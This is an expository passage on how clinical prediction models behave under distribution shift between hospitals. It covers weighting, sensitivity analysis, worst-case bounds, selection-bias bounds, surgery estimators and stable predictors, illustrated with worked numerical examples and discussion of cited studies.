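Although a low effective sample size is a clear warning, a high one does not mean the weights are reliable. *Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport* (2026) compares two ways of computing weights for treatment effects. As overlap got worse, the effective sample size fell from 828 to 134 with the first method and from 899 to 644 with the second. The second method looked more stable because its logistic model had failed to detect the shift, and its bias was four to seven times as large as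 the first method's.

The hospital example shows the same thing. An analyst who forgets to weight gets an effective sample size of 1,000 but the wrong Brier score, 0.120. Replacing each weight with its square root, a common kind of compromise, raises the effective sample size from 500 to 832 but gives a Brier score of 0.147. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) points out that the best degree of correction depends on things the analyst doesn't know, including how accurate the estimated weights are.

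The analyst should therefore check that the weighted source records have the same average covariates as the target. They should also inspect the largest weights and any target patients to whom the classifier gives a probability close to 1 of coming from the target. If a tenth of b's patients are on dialysis and a never admits such patients, no weighting of a's records can represent them, and the estimate describes only the other nine tenths of b's patients.

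### When the graph is wrong

Suppose the analyst assumes covariate shift, but the hospitals differ by the complex shift from the earlier example. Hospital b's covariates are the same under both shifts, so the weights are still 0.5 and 3.

| | Weighted estimate for b | Truth at b |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Brier score | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| Mean predicted risk | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share with the complication | 0.40 | 0.56 |

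The predictor understates the average risk by 0.16, but its accuracy is higher than estimated. Accuracy depends only on how often the alarm is right. It is right more often for b's patients with a raised marker, because 80% of them have the complication instead of the expected 60%. For the other patients, it is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, but there are fewer of them.

The Brier score hides the problem in a different way. For patients with a true risk r and a score f, the expected loss is

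r(1 − r) + (r − f)².

The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures the error in the predicted risk. At b, the first term averages 0.160, below the 0.180 the analyst expected, and the second averages 0.028. Their sum, 0.188, is close to the Brier score the analyst predicted, so if hospital b later measured only the Brier score, it might conclude that the graph was right. Comparing the mean predicted risk with the complication rate would reveal the mistake.

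Before any outcomes arrive from the target, the analyst can check how much a wrong graph would change the performance estimate. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) does this with an "exponential tilt". For a yes-or-no outcome, the tilt multiplies the source's odds by the same factor k at every x. Setting k = 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as covariate shift assumes. The analyst then re-estimates performance for a range of k values.

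Covariates alone cannot determine k, but *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) shows that the target's prevalence can help. If a registry shows that 56% of b's patients have the complication, k must be about 2.5. The estimated risks are then 0.22 and 0.79, close to the true 0.2 and 0.8. The estimated accuracy is 0.79 and the Brier score 0.195. The odds differ by a factor of 2.25 without a raised marker and 2.67 with one, so no single k gives the true accuracy of 0.80, though 2.5 comes close.

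### With only a prevalence, or only the graph

Under label shift, the analyst needs only the outcome's prevalence in the target, not any covariates, and weights each source record by P_target(y) / P_source(y). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) uses such weights to simulate other prevalences when comparing a model's performance across subgroups. In the label-shift example, the weights are 2 for patients with the complication and 0.75 for the others, and they give the correct accuracy of 0.78 at b. If the hospitals differed by covariate shift instead, the true accuracy would be 0.72.

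Sometimes the graph makes it possible to estimate performance in the target without any data from it. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting flu from age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature. Age and exposure affect the risk of flu, while flu and age affect temperature. Sites differ in the ages of their patients and in how they measure temperature, so D has arrows into age and temperature.

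Within each age group, neither exposure nor flu depends on the site, so a predictor that uses age and exposure but not temperature has the same error rates at every site. We can estimate these rates from source data, and any gap between adults and children will carry over to the target. Only the overall accuracy depends on a site's mix of ages. None of this would hold if D also had an arrow into flu, for instance because one site had a vaccination campaign.

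Even when the graph does not determine the predictor's exact performance in the target, it may put bounds on it. In the hospital example, the alarm is right for 90% of patients without a raised marker and 60% of those with one. Under covariate shift, these rates stay the same at any new hospital, so the alarm's overall accuracy there must lie between 60% and 90%, whatever the mix of patients.

### Worst-case bounds from a selection diagram

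Jalaldoust and colleagues extend this idea to any selection diagram. They call an average in the target partially transportable if the source data and the diagram determine a number q such that

E_target[ψ(V)] ≤ q

for every set of causal models that fits the diagram and reproduces the source data. V stands for all the variables, and ψ can be any function of them. If ψ is the predictor's loss, q is an upper limit on its average loss in the target. The limit is tight if no smaller number would do.

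An error rate can never exceed 1, so q = 1 always satisfies the definition. In a similar definition for causal effects, Park and Lee require the limits to lie strictly between 0 and 1. A bound can easily be uninformative. For example, if D has an arrow into Y and the analyst has only one source, the outcome in the target could be the opposite of whatever the predictor says, so no bound below 1 is guaranteed to hold.

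To find q, Jalaldoust and colleagues use canonical models, which replace all hidden causes with a short list of types. Suppose X and Y are yes-or-no variables, X affects Y, and they share a hidden cause. However complicated the hidden cause is, only two facts about a person matter:

- the value of X, which is 0 or 1;
- how Y responds to X: always 0, always 1, the same as X, or the opposite of X.

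This gives eight types of person, and a model consists of their eight probabilities. In the example, the target shares the mechanism of Y with a first source and the mechanism of X with a second. Each response type must therefore be as common in the target as in the first source, and X = 1 must be as common as in the second source. Each source's probabilities must also reproduce its data. The worst error rate is the largest one possible under these equations. Standard software can find it because the error rate and the equations are linear in the probabilities.

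The number of types grows very quickly in larger graphs, so Jalaldoust and colleagues switch to neural causal models, in which one neural network produces each variable from its parents and random noise. Each source has its own model, as does the target. If D has no arrow into a variable for some source, the models for that source and the target share that variable's network, including its parameters. Training fits the source models to their data while maximizing the predictor's loss in the target model. The algorithm first learns any part of the target's distribution that the sources determine, then keeps that part fixed.

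### Searching for the best worst case

The same machinery can look for the predictor whose worst case is least bad. The algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, works as follows:

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Find the compatible target in which it does worst, and generate data from that target.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimise its highest error rate over all the datasets generated so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new target is hardly worse than the earlier ones.

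Jalaldoust and colleagues tried this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell whether a digit was five or more. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other. D had an arrow into colour, so only the frequency of each colour for each label could vary in the target. The worst-case error was about 0.95 for ordinary training, and 0.90 and 0.65 for two methods designed for robustness, all worse than guessing.

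In the new algorithm's first hard target, green almost perfectly predicted a high digit. The retrained classifier relied on colour, so the next target reversed the association. After that, the classifier ignored colour and reached an error of about 0.25, the same as a model trained on grey images. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because only the new algorithm was given the diagram, which marked colour as unreliable.

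The results on smaller examples are less convincing. In the two-variable example, one classifier predicts that Y is the opposite of X. Its error rates in the sources are 0.11 and 0.06, and the paper reports a worst case of 0.18, but the equations allow an error rate of about 0.96. In the first source, 72% of people have X = 1 and Y = 0, and 18% have X = 0 and Y = 1. The hidden cause may have determined Y for all of these people, regardless of X. The target's mechanism for X could then give X = 0 to the first group and X = 1 to most of the second, and the classifier would be wrong about nearly everyone.

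The reported worst case is also too low in the example with three classifiers. The algorithm found a worst-case error rate of 0.05 for the classifier that uses only the near-copy of Y, but 0.10 is possible. The search probably stopped before it reached the maximum. By the theorems, the maximum is a valid bound, but a lower value makes the predictor look safer than it is. For a small graph with yes-or-no variables, solving the equations exactly would be better.

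The method also needs a selection diagram, and Jalaldoust and colleagues concede that these are hard to draw for images or text. They knew the diagram in the digit experiment because they had coloured the images themselves.

### When selection is only partly known

Bounds can also help when the training data are a selected sample and nobody knows exactly how people entered it. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) point out in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* that developers can rarely get detailed records for a whole national population. A census may give the joint distribution of a few variables, such as age and income, and published averages for others.

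Let B be the selection variables for which the developers have individual records from the population, and M the remaining selection variables, which they have only in the selected data. The method assumes that:

- B and M together account for selection, so S is independent of the predictor's inputs X and the outcome Y given B and M;
- every kind of person in the population could appear in the selected data;
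- the loss is never negative.

The first assumption rules out selection that depends directly on the outcome. The bound is

average loss in the population ≤ E[w(B) · φ(X, Y, B) · L | S = 1],

with the two factors

w(b) = P(b) / P(b | S = 1)
φ(x, y, b) = max over m of P(x, y | b, m, S = 1) / P(x, y | b, S = 1).

The factor w is an ordinary importance weight for the variables in B, and the factor φ accounts for M. In the population, P(x, y | b) is an average of P(x, y | b, m) over the values of M, so it cannot exceed the largest of those terms. By the first assumption, that largest term is the same in the selected data, where the developers can estimate it.

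The hospital that learns the outcomes of 80% of its frail patients and 40% of the others shows how loose this can be. Suppose B is empty, M is frailty, and 40% of patients have a raised marker. The alarm's error rate is 0.21 in the records and 0.22 among all patients. With a raised marker, errors are most common among patients who are not frail (50%), and without one, among frail patients (25%). The bound takes the worse group each time:

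0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.35.

The formula in effect treats everyone with a raised marker as not frail and everyone else as frail. If frailty is unrelated to the marker, the true error rate cannot exceed 0.23, however many patients are frail. The formula also does not use the share of patients who are frail, even though the method requires the developers to know it. Here, that share would be enough to calculate the exact error rate, which is 0.22.

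### Nominating the missing variables

The method uses population averages only to work out which variables belong in M. Liu, Wang and Altman assume that the probability of selection depends on a weighted sum of B and the candidate variables. They choose the coefficients so that weighting each selected person by the inverse of that probability reproduces the population's means, variances or both. They repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples and nominate every candidate whose coefficient is clearly different from zero. The outcome and the predictor's inputs cannot be candidates.

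On artificial data and on records from All of Us, a large US research programme, this procedure identified the true selection variables more reliably than choosing at random or by correlation. It scored 0.84 and 0.81 on a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed variables more than wrongly identified ones.

### How well the bound works

In the main test on All of Us, Liu, Wang and Altman treated 255,612 participants as the population, simulated selection on variables such as income, insurance and age, and predicted diagnoses such as diabetes. They considered only tasks where the model's log loss was noticeably higher in the population than in the selected data. For the more complicated of two selection rules, the table shows how often each estimate was at least as high as the true loss, within a small tolerance.

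| Method | Artificial data | All of Us |
|---|---|---|
| The new bound, with nominated variables | 90% | 97% |
| Importance weights for B only | 29% | 82% |
| Weights that match the population's means | 50% | 79% |

The comparison is set up in a way that favours the bound, because the other methods aim at the true loss and even a good one should often fall slightly below it. In both datasets, their estimates were too low by 0.01 to 0.03 on average, whereas the bound was too high by 0.06. In the All of Us tasks, 5% of the bounds were too high by more than 0.17. For scale, a predictor that gives everyone a risk of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.69. The comparison also included only tasks with a real drop in performance, so it doesn't show how often the bound would raise a false alarm about a model that transfers well.

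The most realistic test used MIMIC-IV, a dataset of patients from one Boston hospital, and treated All of Us as the population. Both datasets recorded the outcomes for models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, and the bound came close to the true loss. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two tasks, and the participants in All of Us are themselves volunteers. The researchers also had to map between the different coding systems that the datasets use for diagnoses, so some of the difference between the datasets may come from recording rather than selection, which would violate the method's assumptions. The bound also predicted that a third model, of death within eight hours, would perform worse in All of Us, but the researchers could not check this because All of Us had no outcomes for it.

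The bound can also fall below the true loss, although in theory it should not. This happened more often with small samples, strong selection or many inputs, because some kinds of people were missing from the selected data. In artificial data with normally distributed variables, the bound underestimated the loss about as much as the ordinary methods did. Estimating φ requires estimating probability densities, and with continuous data a few very inaccurate density estimates can dominate the result. Liu, Wang and Altman therefore concentrate on data with few categories.

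One suggestion is to use the model with more confidence if the bound is low and the checks on overlap and independence look good, and to delay deployment if the bound is high and earlier studies also suggest a problem. A high bound on its own is weak evidence against a model. In the frailty example, the bound is 0.35 for an alarm whose true error rate is 0.22. Collecting outcomes for a few hundred of the missing patients would give better evidence.

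## Building a predictor that tolerates the expected shift

Developers who expect a predictor to do badly in the target have four main options:

- keep the predictor and recalibrate its scores;
- reweight the source data and retrain;
- drop the inputs that make the predictor unstable;
- predict from an interventional distribution, which describes a hypothetical population without the unstable mechanism.

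Recalibrating and reweighting need some data about the target population. Dropping inputs and using an interventional distribution need only source data and a graph, so developers can do either before they know where hospitals will use the predictor.

### Recalibrating and reweighting

To recalibrate a predictor, developers usually fit two constants, α and β, to outcomes from the target:

new log-odds = α + β × old log-odds.

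In the outcome-shift example, α = 0.95 and β = 1.07 turn hospital a's risks of 0.1 and 0.6 into hospital b's risks of 0.2 and 0.8. Two constants are always enough to fit two scores, but a predictor with many inputs gives the same score to different kinds of patients. If D has an arrow into Y, those patients' risks may no longer be equal in the target population. Recalibration can't assign them different risks, because its only input is the score.

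Under covariate shift, a model that returns the true risk at every x needs no correction, so reweighting only adds noise. Reweighting can help a model that is too simple to fit well everywhere. For example, the crude predictor gives all of hospital a's patients a risk of 0.2. Retraining it with weights for b would raise this to 0.4, the correct average for b.

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tested a form of reweighting on patients from six academic centres who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. A model trained on surgery-only patients at Johns Hopkins, where 22% were free of recurrence after five years, had an average calibration error below 0.10 at two centres with similar recurrence rates. At Graz, where 62% were free of recurrence, the error was nearly 0.35. The researchers then weighted each training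 cohort so that its predicted risks followed a distribution based on a meta-analysis. This improved average calibration at other centres for three of the five cohorts treated with surgery alone and four of the five that also had chemotherapy. It hardly changed how the models ranked patients.

A patient's weight depends only on the predicted risk, and so only on X. The weights therefore change the mix of patients, but not how often patients with a given X relapse. This means they can't correct for changes in P(Y | X), although the paper presents them as doing so. The improvement probably came from models that fitted imperfectly, since some cohorts were small (one had 70 patients).

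A simpler option from the same study, for hospitals that can't retrain, is to choose the published model whose training cohort had the recurrence rate closest to their own. For surgery-only patients, that model had the best or second-best calibration of the four candidates at every centre. But good calibration did not always make it useful. The Graz model was well calibrated in Cleveland, but it gave nearly everyone a risk between 0.20 and 0.45, and using it to choose treatments was little better than treating everybody.

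### Dropping inputs

A set of inputs Z is stable if Y ⊥ D | Z, the same condition developers check before using a predictor unchanged. Developers can search for the stable set that predicts best. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* gives a simple rule for graphs with no hidden common causes and no arrow from D into Y. Under this rule, developers discard every direct effect of Y that has an arrow from D, along with everything downstream of it, and keep all other inputs.

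The paper's example is a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms. One symptom depends on skin tone, which differs between the source and the target, so the developers drop that symptom. They keep both causes, and they keep the other symptom if its mechanism is the same in both populations. The rule therefore doesn't restrict a predictor to the causes of Y.

With hidden common causes, there may be no single best stable set of inputs. For d inputs, there can be as many as 2^(d/4) stable sets that can't be enlarged without losing stability, which is 1,024 for 40 inputs.

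Sometimes no useful set exists. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give an example about diagnosing lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A, which here does not mean a subgroup). Smoking (K) is a risk factor for cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but the records don't include it. The graph is:

- K → T and K → A
- T → C and A → C
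- D → A, because hospitals have different policies on prescribing aspirin to smokers

Aspirin is a collider on the path D → A ← K → T, so using it as an input opens the path. Using chest pain also opens the path, because chest pain is a descendant of aspirin. The only stable set of inputs is the empty set. A predictor with no inputs would give every patient the overall rate of lung cancer, even though cancer causes chest pain in the same way at every hospital.

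### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria avoid this problem by predicting from a hypothetical population in which something outside the graph sets each patient's aspirin use, A, to its observed value. This intervention, which Pearl writes as do(A), removes every arrow into A, including the one from D. They call the resulting predictor the surgery estimator, after this operation on the graph.

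The derivation starts from the mechanisms in the source:

P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) · P(T | K) · P(A | K) · P(C | T, A).

Only P(A | K) varies between hospitals. Deleting it and summing over the unrecorded K gives

Σ_K P(K) · P(T | K) · P(C | T, A) = P(T) · P(C | T, A).

Dividing by the total over both values of T turns this into a probability of cancer:

P(T | C, do(A)) = P(T) · P(C | T, A) / Σ_t P(t) · P(C | t, A).

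Developers can estimate both factors from the source's records. By comparison, an ordinary model that uses both inputs learns

P(T | C, A) = P(T | A) · P(C | T, A) / Σ_t P(t | A) · P(C | t, A).

The ordinary model differs from the surgery estimator only in using P(T | A) instead of P(T). P(T | A) depends on the prescribing policy, because aspirin use is evidence about whether a patient smokes.

To see how this changes the risks, suppose half of the patients smoke, and 35% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Without aspirin, 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others have chest pain. Aspirin halves both figures. Doctors at the source prescribe aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. One target hospital prescribes it to half of each group, and another to 10% of smokers and 90% of non-smokers.

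| | Surgery estimate | True risk, source | True risk, equal prescribing | True risk, reversed prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, aspirin | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Pain, no aspirin | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| No pain, aspirin | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| No pain, no aspirin | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A perfectly fitted ordinary model returns the source's true risks everywhere. The next table gives the Brier scores.

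| | Source | Equal prescribing | Reversed prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.127 | 0.146 | 0.165 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.141 | 0.130 | 0.120 |
| Overall rate for everyone | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The surgery estimator does worse than the ordinary model at the source, where aspirin use is informative, but better at both targets. Across every possible prescribing policy, its Brier score ranges from 0.117 to 0.143, while the ordinary model's ranges from 0.122 to 0.170.

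But a stable estimator may not be calibrated. The surgery estimator gives every patient with chest pain a risk of 0.5, but 43% of these patients have cancer at the source and 56% do where prescribing is reversed. The formula is the same at every hospital, but it gives the true risks only where prescribing is unrelated to smoking. A hospital that needs accurate risks still has to recalibrate the estimator.

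Surgery can also handle an arrow from D into the outcome, which no choice of inputs can block. In the aspirin graph, the developers would then delete the mechanism of T as well, leaving P(C | T, A) / Σ_t P(C | t, A). This assumes even odds of cancer before the doctor asks about pain, so a patient with pain would get a score of 0.8, which measures the evidence from the symptom rather than the patient's risk of cancer.

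### The algorithm and its guarantees

In larger graphs, the developers may not be able to compute the interventional distribution from the source's records. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria therefore search for one that they can compute:

1. Replace unrecorded variables with bidirected edges, and list the recorded variables M that have an arrow from D.
2. For each subset W of the other inputs, use a standard procedure, the ID algorithm, to check whether the source data determine P(Y | W, do(M)). This step applies only if D has no arrow into Y.
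3. For each subset, also try deleting the arrows into Y, as in the even-odds example.
4. Fit every estimator that passes, and return the one with the lowest loss on held-out source data. If none passes, report failure.

The algorithm is provably sound, meaning that any estimator it returns is stable. It is also complete, so if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. It succeeds whenever a stable set of inputs exists, and in some cases where none does. However, the number of subsets to search doubles with each added input, reaching about a million with 20 inputs.

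In the dementia example, whether the algorithm succeeds depends on whether donepezil affects later dementia. If it has no effect, deleting the arrows into the prescription leaves P(Y | biomarker), the model Butler and colleagues recommend. If it does have an effect, the algorithm fails because the source data can't separate the drug's effect from that of the unrecorded neurodegeneration that led doctors to prescribe it.

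Stability also has a link to worst-case performance. Let f be any continuous function of the inputs, and consider the largest average squared error that f could have in any target that fits the diagram. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria prove that the surgery estimator that uses all the inputs makes this worst case as small as possible if the source data determine it and either of these conditions holds:

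- it equals an ordinary conditional distribution P(Y | W) for some set of inputs W;
- it doesn't depend on the shifted variables M.

An example of the latter is a shifted variable M that affects Y only through W and shares a hidden cause with Y. No set of inputs is stable here, but the surgery estimator Σ_m P(Y | m, W) · P(m) averages over M and is optimal in the worst case. The aspirin example meets neither condition, because the estimate depends on aspirin for patients without pain. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that surgery is the best choice there, although in the numbers above it protects against the worst policies.

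### Simulations and bike rentals

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria simulated the aspirin graph with linear equations. In each run, the sources differed in how strongly smoking affected aspirin use, and the targets covered a much wider range of strengths. Ordinary regression had the lowest error on targets close to the sources, but its error grew quickly on targets further away. The surgery estimator stayed accurate across the whole range. Another method, which selects stable inputs by comparing the sources, kept all the inputs in 70% of 500 runs, although only the empty set is stable.

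The range of targets favoured surgery. The strength of smoking's effect came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in the sources, but ranged from −100 to 100 in the targets. The simulation shows what an extreme shift would do, but it doesn't estimate how likely such a shift is.

Their other test used 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals over two years. The researchers trained on three seasons of a year and predicted rentals in the fourth from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. Nobody knows the true graph, so they drew a plausible one. The table gives the mean squared errors. Anchor regression guards against shifts up to a size the user chooses.

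| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 44.4 |

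Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests. Its average error, 34.7, was slightly higher than the 33.9 of ordinary regression. It also had the largest error in the table, 54.8 against 47.7, which is more worrying because the method is meant to limit the worst case. The graph may have been wrong, or the linear equations may have fitted badly.

### Three levels of stable predictor

*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) sorts stable predictors into three levels by how precisely each can remove an unstable arrow from the graph.

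| Level | What the predictor uses | What it removes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditioning | P(Y ∣ W) for a set of inputs W | Whole paths, including stable ones | Source data |
| 2. Intervening | P(Y ∣ W, do(M)) | Every arrow into M | Source data that determine the result |
| 3. Counterfactuals | Inputs with the effect of one cause removed | A single arrow | As for level 2, plus the form of the equations |

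In one linear example of level 3, the outcome Y affects an input X by an amount that varies between hospitals, and X in turn affects another input, V. Neither X nor V is safe to use unadjusted. But if each unit of X adds λ to V, the developers can use V − λX, which removes the part of V that came through X and keeps V's stable information about Y.

The levels are nested, so anything possible at one level is also possible at the levels above it. Developers who find no stable set of inputs may still find a stable predictor at a higher level if they know enough about the graph and the equations.

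For linear models with normally distributed noise, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria prove that a stable predictor has the same mean squared error in every environment. An unstable predictor does better in a range of environments around the source and much worse outside it. To measure the trade-off, they simulated targets in which the strength of the unstable arrow varied randomly around its source value. The unstable predictor had a lower average error for about two thirds of the spreads they tried for this variation, but a higher worst error for all of them.

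The same trade-off appeared in the bike-rental data, where models were trained on one season and tested on the others. A model with all four weather inputs had an average squared error of 51 in new seasons, and a model with only humidity and wind speed had 58. But the full model's errors had a range of 105, compared with 35 for the smaller model. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the smaller model, because the researchers used data from every season to pick its inputs.

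Developers who can say roughly how much the targets will vary can choose a predictor between the extremes. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria suggest starting from a stable predictor and adding unstable inputs one at a time, as long as each lowers the expected error over the assumed range of targets. This works well on average, but a wrong guess about the range again risks a large error.

### Do causal inputs generalise better?

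Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the common belief that a model should rely on causes. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several places or groups. They used published research to sort the inputs into clear causes of the outcome, arguable causes, likely effects and the rest, then trained about 42,000 models.

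In all 16 tasks, models that used every input had the best accuracy, up to statistical error, in both the original populations and new ones. Their accuracy also fell less than that of models limited to clear causes, and the difference was significant in seven tasks. In a partly different set of seven tasks, the models limited to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome. Adding likely effects to the causes improved accuracy in new populations in all five tasks where this was possible. Special-purpose causal methods, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than standard models trained on the arguable causes.

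*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) found much the same. It trained models on patients aged 75 or under and tested them on older patients. The version that used all variables did better than the one limited to direct causes.

These results are strong evidence against keeping only the causes of an outcome, but weaker evidence against choosing inputs from a selection diagram, which would keep any effect of the outcome whose mechanism is stable. The diagram might also show that the causes are unsafe inputs, because D has an arrow into Y or because the causes share a hidden cause with Y. Either problem may be common here, since Liu and colleagues found that P(Y | X) often changed in census data like those behind several of these tasks.

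Nastl and Hardt checked whether other inputs would have worked. They tried 500 random subsets for each task, and none significantly beat the full set, except for a few in a task about whether students answer questions correctly. Those better subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether students answer correctly. The check is thorough for the smallest task, which has seven inputs, but 500 subsets are a tiny sample of those possible for the two hospital tasks with 7,491 inputs.

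The study also measured accuracy rather than the quality of the predicted risks. The outcome-shift example showed that accuracy can stay high in the target population even when every predicted risk is wrong.

Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in typical tabular data. In their simulations, causal inputs predict better only after a strong shift. They suggest that the populations they studied may be reweighted versions of one another, in which case the best classifier for one would also be best for the others. This is true under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on X, but the best classifier can change if the weights also depend on Y.

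### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shifts

Ordinary training has done well on images too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best results.

One reply is that these datasets rarely contain the shifts that stable predictors guard against. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) examined a pattern known as accuracy on the line, where models more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. They derived conditions under which a shift would expose a model's reliance on an unstable association, and showed that the pattern disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still had the pattern, so a good score on them is weak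 evidence of robustness to such associations.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with a model for detecting collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It could therefore miss the untreated patients who most needed a diagnosis. A benchmark where every hospital's treated patients have tubes would not reveal this failure.

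The argument is limited because, if researchers set aside every benchmark on which ordinary training transfers well, the remaining ones will favour stable predictors almost by construction. Those benchmarks would show which methods still predict well after a harmful shift, but not how often a hospital will face one. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which would at least make the harmful shifts realistic.

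Averages can also hide harm within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for subsets on which the models that did better on the source data did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of the test set. A search for failures will tend to find some by chance, but the examples in each subset also shared recognisable features, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In a hospital, average accuracy could hide this pattern in one group of patients.

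Even when a shift is harmful, removing an unstable association may help only a little. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) trained models on coloured digits whose colour was misleading in the target. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy, invariant risk minimisation 72%, and a model given only grey images 82%. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90%, 91% and 93%. The paper suggests that methods for removing unstable associations work best when the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot, as colour does here. Subtle changes spread over many features are harder to remove.

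### Using a few outcomes from the target

A small number of outcomes from the target can help developers choose between a stable predictor and a more accurate but riskier one. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* analyses this for linear regression. Its method trains one model on the source for each set of inputs that might be stable, then uses the target's outcomes to choose among them:

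1. On half of the target data, fit a model from scratch. Discard any source model that differs from it by more than sampling error could explain.
2. If none is left, use the model fitted to the target.
3. Otherwise, combine the remaining source models using the other half of the data, discard those that are far from the combination, and repeat until no more drop out.

The first step protects against a source model that would do worse than ignoring the source altogether.

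The method needs fewer outcomes when the candidates differ more in the target. If the best candidate beats the others by at least Δ in mean squared error, the number required is roughly proportional to log(number of candidates) / Δ. With far fewer outcomes, no method can reliably gain from choosing among the candidates. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so knowledge of the graph is most useful when the populations differ a lot. When the populations differ little, the developers may be unable to tell which candidate is best, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

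### Choosing a remedy

Butler and colleagues recommend setting a baseline with a model that uses only stable inputs. This baseline is useful because it shows how much accuracy in the source the developers would lose by dropping the unstable inputs. Butler and colleagues also describe it as a lower bound on performance after deployment, which is too strong, because a predictor with stable inputs can still make more errors in the target, as hospital a's predictor does at b under covariate shift.

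The developers may also be able to remove the shift from the data, for instance by editing the ink out of the melanoma photographs, as Butler and colleagues suggest. They could also update the model after deployment, but privacy rules or a lack of computing power may prevent this.

For a screening programme that will run at hundreds of unfamiliar clinics, a stable predictor may be worth some loss of average accuracy, especially if a failure could go unnoticed. A hospital that will collect outcomes within months can risk a less stable predictor and correct it later. The table gives a starting point for each type of shift, assuming the graph is right and the source population includes every kind of patient in the target population.

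| Where the difference enters | No target data | Inputs, prevalence or survey data from the target | Some outcomes from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| D → X → Y (covariate shift) | Keep the predictor | Reweight and retrain if the model is too simple to fit well everywhere | Check calibration and refit if it is poor |
| D → Y → X (label shift) | Trust the ranking, not the risks | Update for the new prevalence | Recalibrate with one constant |
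| D → an effect of Y, or an input that shares a hidden cause with Y | Drop the input, or try surgery if too little remains | Re-measure the variables that changed, if the graph allows it | Test whether the unstable input improves predictions |
| D → a recorded reading, with the true value unchanged | Convert the readings if the conversion is known, or drop them | Measure the same patients with both devices and convert | Refit using the target's readings |
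| D → an unrecorded cause of Y | Record the cause and use it as an input | Survey how common the cause is and average over it | Recalibrate or refit |
| X → Y ← D (outcome shift), or D → X as well (complex shift) | Collect target data before relying on the risks | Multiply all the odds by one factor, as an approximation | Recalibrate, or refit if there are enough outcomes |
| Y → S (selection on the outcome) | Trust the ranking only if Y alone affects selection | Correct the odds using the true prevalence, if Y alone affects selection | Refit using outcomes from the people whom the records missed |
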